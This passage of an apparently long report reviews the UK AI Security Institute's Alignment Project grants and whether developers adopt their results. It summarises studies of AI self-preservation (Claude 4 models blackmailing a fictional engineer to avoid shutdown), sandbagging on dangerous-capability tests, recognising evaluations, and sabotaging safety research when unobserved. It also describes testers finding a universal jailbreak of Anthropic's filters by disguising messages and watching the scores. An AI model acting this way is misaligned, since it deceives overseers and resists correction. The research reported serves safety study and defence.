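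One part of Scientist AI proposes hypotheses and another checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero also trains the checker to have as little agency as possible. It should answer questions without pursuing goals, since a system with no goals would have no motive to deceive anyone.

To adopt the whole design, a developer would have to label its training data by source and build a different kind of model, while its customers were asking for agents that can act. It would be easier to run Scientist AI alongside an ordinary agent to check risky actions. LawZero can test the labelling on small models, but it would need a large one to find out whether the checker can keep up with a frontier agent.

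Silverstein and Ganguli are working on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training to reduce its errors. Physicists sometimes picture this as a ball rolling across a landscape in which height represents error. Standard optimisers in effect add friction, so the ball comes to rest in a valley, but it's hard to predict which one. Two equally deep valleys can correspond to different models, such as one that has learned to help people and one that has learned to produce whatever gets a high rating.

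Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca's method, Energy Conserving Descent, removes the friction. The ball keeps moving, but its path follows a known probability distribution, so researchers can calculate how likely it is to be in each part of the landscape. The project will test whether they can also use the method to influence training, for example by steering it towards a complex but aligned solution when a simpler, misaligned one is available.

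To adopt the method, a developer would have to replace a component that it has tuned the rest of its training around. It might do so for commercial reasons, because the project will also test whether changing the model's attention blocks, which relate words to one another, can make training faster and improve performance. If a developer adopted the method for its speed, the grant would pass the use test but probably not the consequence test. Academics can run the early experiments on small models.

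Van Roy's own project, "A Mathematical Model of Misalignment", will describe in general terms how a training process can produce a misaligned AI system that poses a catastrophic risk, according to Stanford MS&E. If the model identified a feature of training that made this more likely, a developer could remove that feature. But a model general enough to cover every training process might be too abstract to identify a specific feature.

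Duchi's project studies what data an AI agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences. Developers often show raters two answers and record which one they prefer. If raters choose a short answer over a long one in 60% of comparisons, there are at least two possible explanations. Everyone might lean slightly towards short answers and sometimes pick the long one, or 60% of people might always want short answers while 40% always want long ones. When each rater makes the comparison only once, the data look the same either way. In the second case, though, the model should find out what the user wants. A developer could use this kind of research by changing what it asks its raters. Academics could test the idea with volunteers and an open model.

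Jiang's work on rare failures would be among the easiest for a developer to use. If a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of a million, a developer that tests it on 100,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures. But if people have 100 million conversations a day with the model, it will give dangerous advice about 100 times a day. Jiang plans to estimate such risks with statistical tools that other fields already use for rare events, according to Amii (2026), the Alberta research institute where she and Kong are fellows. A developer could add her estimates to its safety tests without changing how it trains the model, and she can develop the method on open models.

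Models may learn to cheat on tasks or hide what they are doing. Kong is studying whether developers can reliably correct this with further training while people are using the model. If they can't, they will need more fundamental safeguards and won't be able to rely on fixing problems after release.

Kahn's project is further from anything a developer could use. It uses simulated particle physics, where the researcher chooses the underlying quantities and can check whether the model found them. That check is hard to do for a model trained on a billion web pages, because nobody knows exactly what the model ought to learn from them. Jin, also at Toronto, is using game theory to look for guarantees that several AI agents working together won't misbehave. A developer could use such guarantees to decide what a team of agents may do without supervision, if real agents met the assumptions behind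 them.

The ELLIS Institute team wants to measure and reduce models' ability to recognise tests, partly by reading and changing their internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), which has no known link to the grant, illustrates this approach with a probe, a simple program that examines a model's internal activity for signs that it has recognised a test. The researchers built the probe from simple pairs of examples, and it also worked on benchmarks they hadn't used to build it. They could use the same probe to strengthen or weaken the signs of recognition and see whether the model's behaviour changed.

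That paper studied six models whose weights anyone can download. A developer could add a probe to its pre-release tests to check whether the model behaves worse when it seems to think the situation is real.

The ELLIS researchers have already written papers on this subject, including one on whether models recognise tests themselves or only the format of the questions. Another has a co-author listed as Z. Jin, apparently Zhijing Jin of Toronto, so two of the winning teams seem to have worked together. It is unclear whether the grant paid for either paper.

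### Few results after nine months

By early December 2026, at least two substantial papers had acknowledged money from the Alignment Project. Both came out in September, about seven months after the institute announced the awards. Other winners may have published without mentioning the grant.

Two papers is a small output for 60 projects, but it doesn't show that the fund has failed, because some teams had to recruit staff first and the ELLIS grant lasts two years. However, the institute recommended four to six months for the projects it funded directly, so more results should probably have appeared by now, unless most of those teams got longer grants.

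Safety researchers wrote one of the two papers, which tests a technique that AI companies are already interested in. Economists wrote the other, which contains no experiments.

### Can a model learn its principles from documents?

Developers first pretrain a model on a huge amount of text, then use post-training to teach it how to behave. Post-training can't cover every situation the model will meet, so some researchers have added a stage in between, called alignment midtraining, which trains the model on many documents about the principles it should follow. They hope the model will apply these principles in situations that post-training didn't cover.

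In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Arcadia Impact, looked for conditions under which this fails. To limit the influence of what the models had already learned, they invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns trading crews to sea voyages. They trained some models on documents about clerks who follow a charter. Under the charter, each voyage goes to a qualified crew, with preference for those with the fewest voyages that year, and price is never mentioned. They trained other models on documents about clerks who try to maximise profit by hiring the cheapest crew.

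The researchers then trained the models on 8,192 examples of clerks making choices. In every example, the right crew under the charter was also the cheapest, so the models couldn't tell from the examples alone which motive to adopt. Finally, the researchers gave the models cases in which the two motives led to different crews.

Midtraining worked well at first. GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model with about 110 billion parameters, followed the charter 90% of the time when trained on the charter documents and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time when trained on the profit documents.

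The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the clerk broke the charter to save money. The model trained on the charter documents now followed the charter only 13% of the time. Fewer than 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) of conflicting examples had outweighed 190 million tokens of documents. The reverse effect was weaker. When 2% of the examples favoured the charter, the profit-trained model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time instead of 92%.

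The model's answers in conversation hardly changed. It could still recite the charter, and its stated preference was still for following rules over making a profit. A developer that checked the model's values by asking about them would have missed the problem. After the conflicting examples, the model also became much less likely to choose the charter's crew as that crew got more expensive, whereas before, price had made little difference to its choice.

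Another experiment tested whether models would follow rules they had seen only in documents. The charter had seven clauses, but the examples now demonstrated only five. GLM followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a version that hadn't been trained on the charter documents. For Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The benefit shrank in both models when the documents described those two clauses without showing anyone following them. This is a problem for midtraining, because its main attraction is that it might teach behaviour nobody can demonstrate.

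The researchers got a worse result with "Python 4", an invented programming language in which every line ends with two semicolons. As they trained models on examples that used four of its eight unusual rules, the models followed the other four less often.

The type of post-training also mattered. In most of the experiments, models learned by copying examples, but when the researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards good choices, the charter documents' effect on another Gemma model fell from 34% to 8%. A version that reasoned before answering sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheaper crew anyway. Baines and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

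A developer could use these findings without adopting a new technique. It would search its post-training data for examples that contradict its principles, because even a few might undo the midtraining. It would also demonstrate as many of its rules as possible and test models on tasks where following a rule has a downside. Cleaning the data and running the tests would take staff time but wouldn't necessarily delay a release.

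Other academics can repeat the experiments, since the models are free to download. But they can't tell whether the results hold for frontier models, because companies don't publish their full training methods. Baines and colleagues expect that developers have better versions of midtraining than the public ones used in the study. The team relied mainly on one simple setting and usually ran each experiment once, so some of the exact percentages could change if someone repeated the work.

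Developers were already studying the question. Baines and colleagues cite OpenAI researchers who reported in March 2026 that the effects of midtraining tend to disappear when a model later learns to reason. In May, Anthropic researchers reported that some effects can survive reinforcement learning. The grant paid for independent evidence on a question where the companies' results were mixed. That evidence is useful, but OpenAI had already found reasons to doubt that midtraining's effects last. Coefficient Giving also helped fund the paper, which makes it harder to say what the institute's money added.

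### Economists design rules for AI agents

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) apply mechanism design to AI agents. This branch of economics studies how to write rules for people whose preferences or abilities are hidden. For example, an auctioneer doesn't know how much each bidder would pay, but good auction rules can make honest bidding worthwhile. The paper treats an AI agent as if it had stable preferences, without making any claim about what happens inside it.

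Their theory assumes that an agent can hide an ability but can't fake one. For example, a model that can write a computer virus can deliberately fail a test of that skill, which researchers call sandbagging, but a model without the skill can't pass the test.

Whether sandbagging makes a test useless depends on how ability relates to alignment. If more capable agents are better aligned, the developer can reward good test results with more freedom. A capable agent then benefits from showing what it can do, and a weaker, less trustworthy agent can't imitate it. In the paper's simple example, the developer does as well as if it knew the agent's abilities and preferences perfectly.

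If more capable agents are worse aligned, the developer would want to restrict the ones with the best results. But an agent could then avoid the restrictions by doing badly on purpose, so the developer's best option is to ignore the results and give every agent the same permissions.

AI companies often add safeguards when a model does well on tests of dangerous abilities. If the theory applies, this policy gives a misaligned model a reason to fail them. A developer could respond by applying the safeguards regardless of the results, which might make weaker models less useful, or by looking for tests that a model can't fail on purpose.

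Bergemann and colleagues also study how a weak AI model could supervise a stronger one. Suppose a strong agent decides what share of a client's savings to put into the stock market. The right share is 50%, but the agent has an upward bias of 20 percentage points and would choose 70%. The supervisor can identify the bias, perhaps by reading the agent's reasoning, but not the right share. When the supervisor reports the bias, the rules impose a penalty on buying stocks that exactly offsets the bias, so the agent chooses 50%.

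The supervisor may also be biased. If it prefers a share 10 points too high, it can report that the agent's bias is only 10 points. The penalty will then be too small, and the agent will choose 60%, the share the supervisor prefers.

The solution is to deter the supervisor from lying by adding rewards for two absurd choices. In this example, these could be borrowing money to invest 160% of the savings or betting 60% of them against the market. The agent finds these choices worthwhile only if the supervisor has misreported its bias and the right share is close to 0% or 100%. If all shares from 0% to 100% are equally likely to be right, and losses grow with the square of the error, the supervisor loses about three times as much by lying as by being honest. It therefore reports its true bias, and the client gets the right share. The developer needs to know only the largest bias the supervisor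 could have, not its direction.

A trap like this would be dangerous in practice because the supervisor has to estimate the agent's bias exactly. If the estimate were off by 10 points, the agent would choose one of the absurd options about a tenth of the time. No bank would accept that from an agent managing savings, so a developer would need a version that tolerates mistakes before changing how it rewards its models.

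Another example in the paper compares reducing an agent's average bias with reducing the developer's uncertainty about that bias. Each improvement raises the value of the other, so a developer that worked only on alignment would benefit less from that work than one that also tried to understand its models better.

The examples are deliberately simple, and Bergemann and colleagues hope that they will lead to experiments. A university team could start by checking whether small open models sandbag when the rules reward it. The theory also treats an agent's work as a single choice, but real agents take a long series of actions, and a developer can change the rules after seeing the first few.

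The grant also covers memory, which the paper mentions only briefly as future work. Developers can make an AI system forget things, which they can't do with a human employee. An agent that doesn't remember whether it has already passed its tests can't be sure that its current task is real, so it may behave well in case someone is checking. This fails if the agent can recognise a test from the way it looks, a possibility the ELLIS team is investigating.

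Bergemann and Morris are the clearest example so far of what the institute hoped its agenda for outsiders would achieve. Their co-author, Andrew Koh, is less of an outsider to AI, since he lists affiliations with both Google DeepMind and Columbia University. The three thank Jacob Pfau, who has worked on the institute's alignment team, for helpful conversations.

*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) cited the paper by Bergemann and colleagues in October, about a month after their paper appeared. The newer paper's title matches the first subject they had recommended for future research, rules that change over time. This citation is only a small sign of field-building, and it doesn't show that the grant brought anyone else into alignment research.

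## Checking whether frontier developers use the work

The first two papers known to acknowledge Alignment Project money came out in September 2026, so developers have had about three months to use them. Company reports on models released in 2025 could not have mentioned either paper. Developers have had longer to use the systemic safety projects, but most of those projects don't suggest changes for developers to make. It is too early to expect much influence, but it is already possible to describe what it would look like.

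| Route | What would count as a positive finding | Where it might appear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Results | A developer trains or tests a model with a grantee's method | Model reports, safety frameworks, company research posts |
| Hiring | A grantee takes a safety job at a developer, and her work there changes a model | Staff pages, affiliations on new papers |
| Research agenda | A company team takes up a question it had neglected | Company papers, job adverts |
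| Working relationship | A developer changes something after a conversation that the fund made possible | Joint papers, acknowledgements, lists of advisers |
| Outside evidence | A developer responds to a grantee's criticism | Company statements, evidence to Parliament |

Developers publish model reports, often called system cards, to describe how they tested a new model. Their safety frameworks set out what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. Developers don't have to list where each idea came from in either document, so a grantee's absence would be weak evidence that a developer hadn't used their work.

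### OpenAI tries an outside idea

One well-documented case of an outside result reaching a developer involves Geodesic Research, a small nonprofit in Cambridge. Geodesic has several ties to the institute, but it isn't clear that an institute grant paid for the work.

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues asked whether AI models behave badly partly because their training text includes so much about AI behaving badly. They trained four versions of a small language model from scratch, varying only the text about AI. For one version, about 1% of the training text was invented documents in which an AI faces a temptation and does the right thing.

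The researchers then gave the models thousands of dilemmas. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developer's specification or to the AI's own values. On dilemmas that resembled the invented documents, the ordinary model chose the bad option 45% of the time, and the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose it 9% of the time. Removing most of the text about AI from the training data lowered the rate only to 31%. Much of the benefit remained after post-training. Adding the documents near the end of basic training worked nearly as well as including them throughout, so the method takes little compute.

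Two months later, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a test of the same documents on a much stronger model, about the size of the company's o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy of the model on documents about well-behaved AI, another on documents about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. They then trained all three in mathematics, coding and reasoning, without any safety training that might have hidden the documents' effect.

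On the original dilemmas, the copy trained on documents about good AI still did best, but by a smaller margin. On a broader set of chat tests, documents about bad AI helped about as much as those about good AI. The researchers also tested the models as agents, including on coding problems that they could pass only by cheating, and on average the three copies behaved equally well. OpenAI concluded that the documents "did not meaningfully improve the alignment of our model".

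This case nearly passes the use test. OpenAI imitated its real training process, but on an experimental model. The work would count as used if the result helped OpenAI decide whether to train its products this way, but the company hasn't said whether it did. Counting citations would be misleading, because OpenAI cited the paper repeatedly while reporting that the idea hadn't worked.

The institute's share of the credit is also uncertain. One of its researchers, David Africa, co-wrote the paper. Geodesic Research's two founders received a $124,660 project grant (about £93,000) from the institute before they set up the organisation in July 2025, according to Geodesic's appeal for donations. The grant's size would fit the Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, but Geodesic didn't name the programme or say what the grant was for. The institute also provided computing time worth about $500,000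 for the first quarter of 2026, but the paper came out in January, so most of that time came too late for its main experiments.

OpenAI might have looked into the idea anyway. Tomek Korbak, the lead author on its post, had published research on building human preferences into pretraining in 2023. He also advises Geodesic.

The developer's experiment changed Geodesic Research's plans. Geodesic now accepts that its original technique can't solve every problem once a model has gone through a company's full post-training, and it has started to study which kinds of early training best withstand the later stages. Geodesic's research has had a less visible effect on the developer's models.

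### Anthropic started earlier

Geodesic makes a stronger claim about adoption. It says that frontier developers "are now using these techniques in production" and gives Anthropic as its example. Anthropic does use a similar method, but it started before Geodesic's paper appeared.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic responded when Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. As one remedy, Anthropic trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how its models should behave, and on stories about AI characters who behave admirably. In one experiment, this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the documents weren't about blackmail.

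Anthropic has used the techniques in the post for every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Tice and colleagues used Opus 4.5 to write their dilemmas, so it was already available during their research. Anthropic therefore can't have got the idea from the finished paper, although it could have heard about the work earlier or drawn on it for later models.

The idea predates Geodesic's work on it. Tice and colleagues say they were inspired by essays from several writers, including Alex Turner, who works at Google DeepMind. Companies and outside researchers exchange ideas like this for months before anyone publishes an experiment. If a developer later adopts a grantee's method, the institute will need to show that the grantee contributed something the company didn't already have.

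### Hiring and its counterfactual

Most Alignment Project grantees have had their money for less than a year, and some grants last two years, so few grant-funded researchers will be looking for a new job yet. Andrew Koh already listed an affiliation with Google DeepMind when his paper with Bergemann and Morris came out, so he is not an example of a developer hiring someone because of a grant.

People also leave the companies. Kyle O'Brien worked at Microsoft before he joined Geodesic. Africa, a co-author of the grant-funded study of midtraining, has left the institute and now works with Irving at Resolution.

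Developers also have their own ways of finding new researchers. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that the grant-funded study later tested. Its two lead authors developed the method while on Anthropic's fellowship programme. A talented grantee might have reached Anthropic through that programme without the institute's help.

Comparing the 60 winning teams with the 41 that lost in the final round would help here too. Suppose that by 2028 developers have hired six of the winning teams' lead researchers and four of the losing teams'. Both rates would be about 10%, which would suggest that the grants made little difference to hiring. The institute could easily make this comparison, since it has both lists.

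Even if the grants did lead to more hiring, the effect on safety might be small. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Irving argued that many safety researchers at AI companies should leave for governments or nonprofits. The companies already employ many such researchers, he said, so one more makes less difference there. On that view, a grantee who joins a developer may be giving up a more useful job.

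### Has the agenda changed what companies study?

The institute asked for a lot of theory in its agenda. About a year after the agenda came out, Irving told 80,000 Hours that the companies "just aren't doing any theory hardly at all". He has an interest in saying this, because Resolution's plan depends on doing work that the companies neglect. The claim also isn't literally true, since Brown-Cohen has worked on the theory of debate at Google DeepMind. But Irving helped lead the institute when it wrote the agenda, so he would have good reason to say so if companies had started to follow it.

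Irving thinks companies avoid theory because experiments have worked so well for them. Machine learning has advanced for decades because people tried things and kept what worked, and researchers at the companies see this every week. In 2018 or 2019, he was already arguing about a related question at OpenAI with Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic. Amodei expected that a model trained on enough good behaviour would keep behaving well as it became more capable. Irving doubted this would hold once models became more capable than the people supervising them.

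A list of research questions is unlikely to settle such an old disagreement. Irving also described the strategy of the institute's alignment team as a bet on field-building, so changing what companies study may never have been its main aim.

There is better evidence that companies influence what outsiders study. Geodesic Research moved away from training models from scratch partly because developers said they could more easily add a new stage to a model they had already trained. The change makes Geodesic's research easier for companies to use, but it also brings that research closer to work the companies were already doing, so it is less likely to pass the counterfactual test.

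### Conversations with company researchers

Geodesic works closely with developers. Its advisers are Korbak at OpenAI, Turner at Google DeepMind and Alex Cloud at Anthropic, and Africa was its research sponsor at the institute. The advisers tell the group which risks they and their colleagues worry about. They also help it design experiments that will persuade a company's staff to study the idea themselves, as OpenAI did with the documents about well-behaved AI.

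It's unclear how much the institute influenced these relationships, and nothing links them to companies' contributions to the Alignment Project. OpenAI announced its contribution in February 2026 and published its test of Geodesic's documents in March. Its researchers had probably begun the experiments before the announcement, and Korbak had his own reasons to be interested.

To show that co-funding made a difference, somebody would have to record who met whom. The institute could ask grantees on their monthly calls which company researchers they had spoken to, how they had met and what happened next. In two years it would have evidence that outsiders can't collect, because most of these conversations leave no public record.

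### A grant-funded criticism of a method in use

The grant-funded study of midtraining by Baines and colleagues is the best current candidate for influencing developers through outside evidence. The researchers tested a technique similar to one that Anthropic uses in its commercial models, and found that small amounts of conflicting training data can undo its effect. Midtraining on more text, up to a billion tokens, didn't solve the problem, and the mix of examples in the final training stage still mattered more.

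Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits lasted through reinforcement learning, which seems to contradict this result, but the two teams used different training after the documents. Anthropic's researchers used exercises that reward harmless behaviour, which pushed the model in the same direction as the documents. In the study by Baines and colleagues, the later training either left the model's motive open or included examples that pointed the other way. OpenAI's later training rewarded correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and coding, and the effects also mostly faded.

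The three sets of experiments suggest that midtraining reliably helps only when later training supports it. That would be useful for developers to know, because companies are adding more and more exercises that reward a model for finishing a task, and some of these exercises may accidentally reward it for breaking a rule.

A positive finding would be a statement from Anthropic that it had searched its post-training data for such conflicts because of the study, or had changed a model after finding some. A vaguer response would be hard to interpret, because Kutasov and colleagues had already written that their methods couldn't replace good reinforcement learning. Baines and colleagues also asked companies to publish more about how they train their models, which would at least let outsiders check whether the study's results apply to those models.

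### What direct testing achieved

The institute's own tests of models have led to documented changes. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes one example, from work with the institute and its American counterpart. Government testers tried to get past the filters that stop Claude from helping people with dangerous tasks, such as making biological weapons. They found a way to disguise harmful conversations from the filters that worked on many different requests, known as a "universal jailbreak". Anthropic says it then restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attacks instead of blocking only that technique.

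This passes the use test, because the finding changed a safeguard on a commercial product. It probably passes the consequence test too, since redesigning a safeguard takes more engineering time than blocking a single attack. The counterfactual is less certain, because Anthropic's own testers hadn't found the weakness by then but might have found it later. The account comes from Anthropic, which benefits from looking cooperative, though it also had to admit that its filters had failed.

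Much of the difference came from access to Anthropic's systems. Anthropic gave the testers several prototypes of its filters, a version of the model without them, and the filters' scores for each message. A tester could disguise a message, see that the score had barely changed, and adjust the next attempt. The grantees who studied midtraining had no such access, so they couldn't tell whether Claude had the problem they found.

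Timing also mattered. The testers could examine safeguards before release, while Anthropic's engineers were still working on them, and report a problem the same day. A grantee has to win funding, hire people, run the experiments and write a paper. By then the company may have replaced both the model and the training method.

The AI Security Institute tests whether models will assist with crimes such as embezzlement, and tells developers where they need to train the models to refuse. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the institute had already strengthened companies' safeguards as "an independent voice and source of research", but he gave no examples.

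But direct testing can't replace research. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, placed models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety work. They warned that their tests might miss a model that sabotages research only when it is very confident it won't be caught. The models were poor at telling the institute's simulations from real use, which is reassuring, but a future model might be better at it. The ELLIS Institute team is using its grant to study this problem.

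This suggests that some grants could influence developers more directly. If the ELLIS researchers find a better way to detect when a model suspects it is being tested, the institute's staff could use it the next time a company gives them early access to a model. The company would then receive a finding about its own unreleased model. For projects on testing and monitoring, this is probably more promising than waiting for a company engineer to read the paper.

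### Evidence from medical research

Economists have measured public science's effect on companies more carefully in medicine than in AI. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (2019), Pierre Azoulay and colleagues studied grants from the US National Institutes of Health. Simply counting patents in well-funded areas would be misleading, because both the government and drug companies put more money into areas that look promising.

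The researchers used a quirk of the funding rules to get around this. Reviewers score proposals alongside others from the same area of science, but separate institutes for cancer, heart disease and so on provide the money. Each institute funds its best-scoring proposals until its budget runs out. One proposal can therefore be funded while another with a similar score is not, because one concerns cancer and the other diabetes. These differences have little to do with how promising the science is, so the researchers could use them to estimate what the extra money achieved.

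They found that an extra $10 million in public funding led to about 2.7 additional patents by private companies. About half of the benefit appeared in diseases other than the one the money was meant for. Looking only for the expected use would have missed much of the effect.

At the same rate, the Alignment Project's £27 million (about $36 million) would lead to roughly ten patents. This isn't a forecast, because AI companies can put an idea into a training run without telling anyone, while drug companies patent their discoveries and often cite the research behind them. A successful treatment can also earn a drug company billions, whereas a safer training method may bring in no extra revenue. Only a handful of developers train frontier models, so fewer companies could pick up a neglected finding than in pharmaceuticals and biotechnology.

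Two lessons probably carry over. Public research can change what private companies do even when nobody orders them to use it, and the benefits often turn up somewhere unexpected, as when a theorem about debate might end up in software for checking mathematical proofs. The method could also carry over if the institute published its scores and funding decisions. Economists could then compare topics that narrowly won funding with topics that narrowly missed it, and see which appeared more often in developers' papers.

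### What companies can afford to ignore

When OpenAI joined the fund, it proposed that developers do the work that requires frontier models and huge amounts of computing power, while outsiders explore ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organization's roadmap". It also wanted outsiders to prepare for the possibility that today's main methods will stop working as AI improves.

This is a sensible way to divide research, but if an idea doesn't fit any company's plans, no company has staff ready to try it. OpenAI quickly tested Geodesic's documents because they fitted easily into its existing training process. Testing a new optimiser or a system without goals of its own would take far more effort, and the company could decline without explaining why.

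In its appeal for donations, Geodesic Research named a failure to coordinate with developers as one of the two most likely reasons its work might achieve nothing. It has responded by concentrating on simple methods that it can package and hand over. Few mathematicians or economists would organise their research around a company's training process, and the AI Security Institute didn't ask its grantees to.

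The insurance argument is stronger. A company that ignores a theoretical result in 2026 may need it in 2028 if its usual methods start to fail, and the result will exist only if somebody has funded the work in advance. Irving hopes research at Resolution will follow a similar path, from a proof to small experiments and then to larger ones with the companies' help.

But companies may have commercial reasons not to use a method even after it is shown to work. Irving thinks the training methods that prove safe could be two to ten times slower than the ones that don't. A developer racing its competitors would find it hard to accept that slowdown, however good the evidence was, and a grant can't stop those competitors from using faster methods. Irving told 80,000 Hours that even slight pressure from governments to coordinate could make the difference.

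## Judging whether the money is large and lasting enough

The Alignment Project's influence depends partly on whether £27 million (about $36 million) is a lot of money for this kind of research and whether more will follow. A company can ignore one neglected idea without anyone noticing, but it would find it harder to ignore a field that published strong results every year.

### How the fund compares with others

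The British government was already paying for a larger programme, Safeguarded AI, which ARIA, its agency for high-risk research, announced in 2024. Transformer described it as a £59 million project. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams working on formal verification (proving mathematically that software behaves as intended) and related mathematics.

The frontier developers Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also have a joint fund. Together with several charities, they put over $10 million into the AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded. Google DeepMind has also backed a $10 million call for research on systems in which many AI agents interact.

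Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, spends far more. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

| Fund | Who pays | Amount | What the amount covers | Size relative to the Alignment Project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
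| Alignment Project | Governments, companies and charities | £27 million ($36 million) | One round of over 60 projects | 1 |
| Safeguarded AI | British government, through ARIA | £59 million ($79 million) | One research programme | 2.2 |
| AI Safety Fund | Four developers and several charities | Over $10 million (£7.5 million) | All grants since late 2023 | 0.3 |
| Multi-agent call | Google DeepMind among the backers | $10 million (£7.5 million) | One call for proposals | 0.3 |
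| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | Private donors | $351 million (£263 million) | AI safety, security and field-building | 10 |
| Coefficient Giving, 2026 | Private donors | Over $1 billion (£750 million) expected | The same areas | 28 |

The last two rows cover much more than alignment research. When Transformer counted only technical alignment and oversight projects, it found that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest charitable funder, had funded about $12 million of them in 2024. The Alignment Project was large by that measure when it opened in July 2025 with an initial £15 million (about $20 million).

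The Alignment Project's total looks much smaller now. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety, almost ten times as much. Single nonprofits have also raised sums similar to the project's total. FAR.AI secured over $30 million in commitments during 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, so each year's funding would roughly equal the Alignment Project's total.

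The AI Safety Fund is the closest comparison, because three of the developers behind it also back the Alignment Project. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the fund's latest 11 grantees share just over $5 million, an average slightly below the institute's. The organisation that managed the fund announced its own closure in June 2025, and the Forum took over the remaining money to spend on "narrowly-scoped research projects". The developers' fund has therefore been smaller than the government's and not especially stable.

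### About eight hours of OpenAI's revenue

OpenAI's revenue was reportedly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $4.5 million an hour. At that rate, OpenAI takes in the $7.5 million it gave to the Alignment Project in about an hour and 40 minutes, and an amount equal to the entire fund in about eight hours.

Revenue isn't a very good measure for comparison, because OpenAI spends more than it earns. Comparing the fund with each company's spending on alignment research would be more useful, but the companies don't usually publish that figure.

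A government announcement in October 2026 gives a better idea of what developers will offer a British public project. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) said OpenAI and Anthropic would give up to £200 million in credits for their models to a planned laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. That is about 36 times OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project. Credits cost the companies less than cash, and the laboratory will promote their products by using them, but the institute could probably still have asked for more.

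Whether £27 million is enough depends on what kind of research the institute wants to fund. The money can't pay for experiments as large as those developers run. Theory is much cheaper, since a mathematician mainly needs a salary. At £100,000 a year per researcher, including overheads, £27 million would pay for 270 years of work by one researcher, which is a lot for a subject with few theorists.

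People may also be harder to find than money. Coefficient Giving says that AI safety and biosecurity have more promising projects than people to work on them. If so, a fund that persuades economists and physicists to work on alignment is adding researchers whom a much richer donor can't easily get by spending more.

### The second round that didn't open

The second round that ministers had promised for summer 2026 didn't open. By August, the AI Security Institute had told visitors to the project's website not to expect a similar programme that year. It gave no reason, and no dates for the other academic grants it still expected to offer. It did say the funders might consider projects above the £1 million limit in future.

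The institute's leadership also changed soon after its move to the Cabinet Office. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported in August that Adam Beaumont, the interim director, was returning to the intelligence agency GCHQ. Jade Leung, previously chief technology officer, became vice-chair in September, as the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced. The institute hasn't linked these changes to the second round, and the timing alone doesn't show a link.

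In October the Treasury promised the institute an extra £120 million. It said the money would pay for testing, research and technical standards, but didn't mention grants to outsiders. In June the AISI website still listed the institute's grant funding as "over £15 million". Spending that much again would use about an eighth of the new money. The same package includes a £25 million challenge fund for British companies working on AI and cyber security, so the government is still interested in competitions.

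The institute doesn't appear to have announced another alignment round since then. It had planned larger follow-on grants for systemic safety but apparently never offered them, so a cautious researcher might not count on any promised second phase.

### The alignment team founds Resolution

Geoffrey Irving, whose team ran the Alignment Project, left the institute in 2026. In *Reflections on AISI*, he called the job his favourite to date and said he was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons. He also said he would start a nonprofit to research alignment.

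Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from the alignment team helped him found the new organisation, and more of their colleagues joined it. The other founders came from Timaeus, a research group that uses a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to study how models learn. One of them, Daniel Murfet, had given up a permanent university post in pure mathematics to work on it. They launched as Sequent in June and later changed the name to Resolution. Most of the staff will be in Berkeley, with some in London and Melbourne, and the founders want 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

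Resolution initially hoped to raise $100–150 million. Its *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that it received $160 million (about £120 million), which Coefficient Giving describes as its largest AI safety grant ever. Of that, $108 million is certain, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution recruits and how much computing power it needs.

Coefficient Giving's grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation, while the Alignment Project took 29 weeks from launch to announcing its winners. The comparison is a little unfair to the institute, which had to judge over 800 applications, many from people it had never met. Coefficient Giving was judging one proposal from a well-known researcher, and its typical grants now need active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. A government department would struggle to defend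 spending public money that way, especially to rejected applicants.

Resolution's grant is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project, but it may not buy more human work. If the money lasts four years and Resolution averages 60 staff, it would pay for 240 person-years of work at about $670,000 each. The institute could pay for slightly more than that at university rates. Resolution intends to pay well above academic salaries and spend heavily on AI models that do part of the research. It is betting that a few experienced people with a lot of computing power will achieve more than a larger number of academics.

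### Why its founders wanted one large, independent organisation

The founders argue that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how companies train their largest models. They think small groups will find doing so especially hard in the next two or three years, because it takes engineers as well as theorists.

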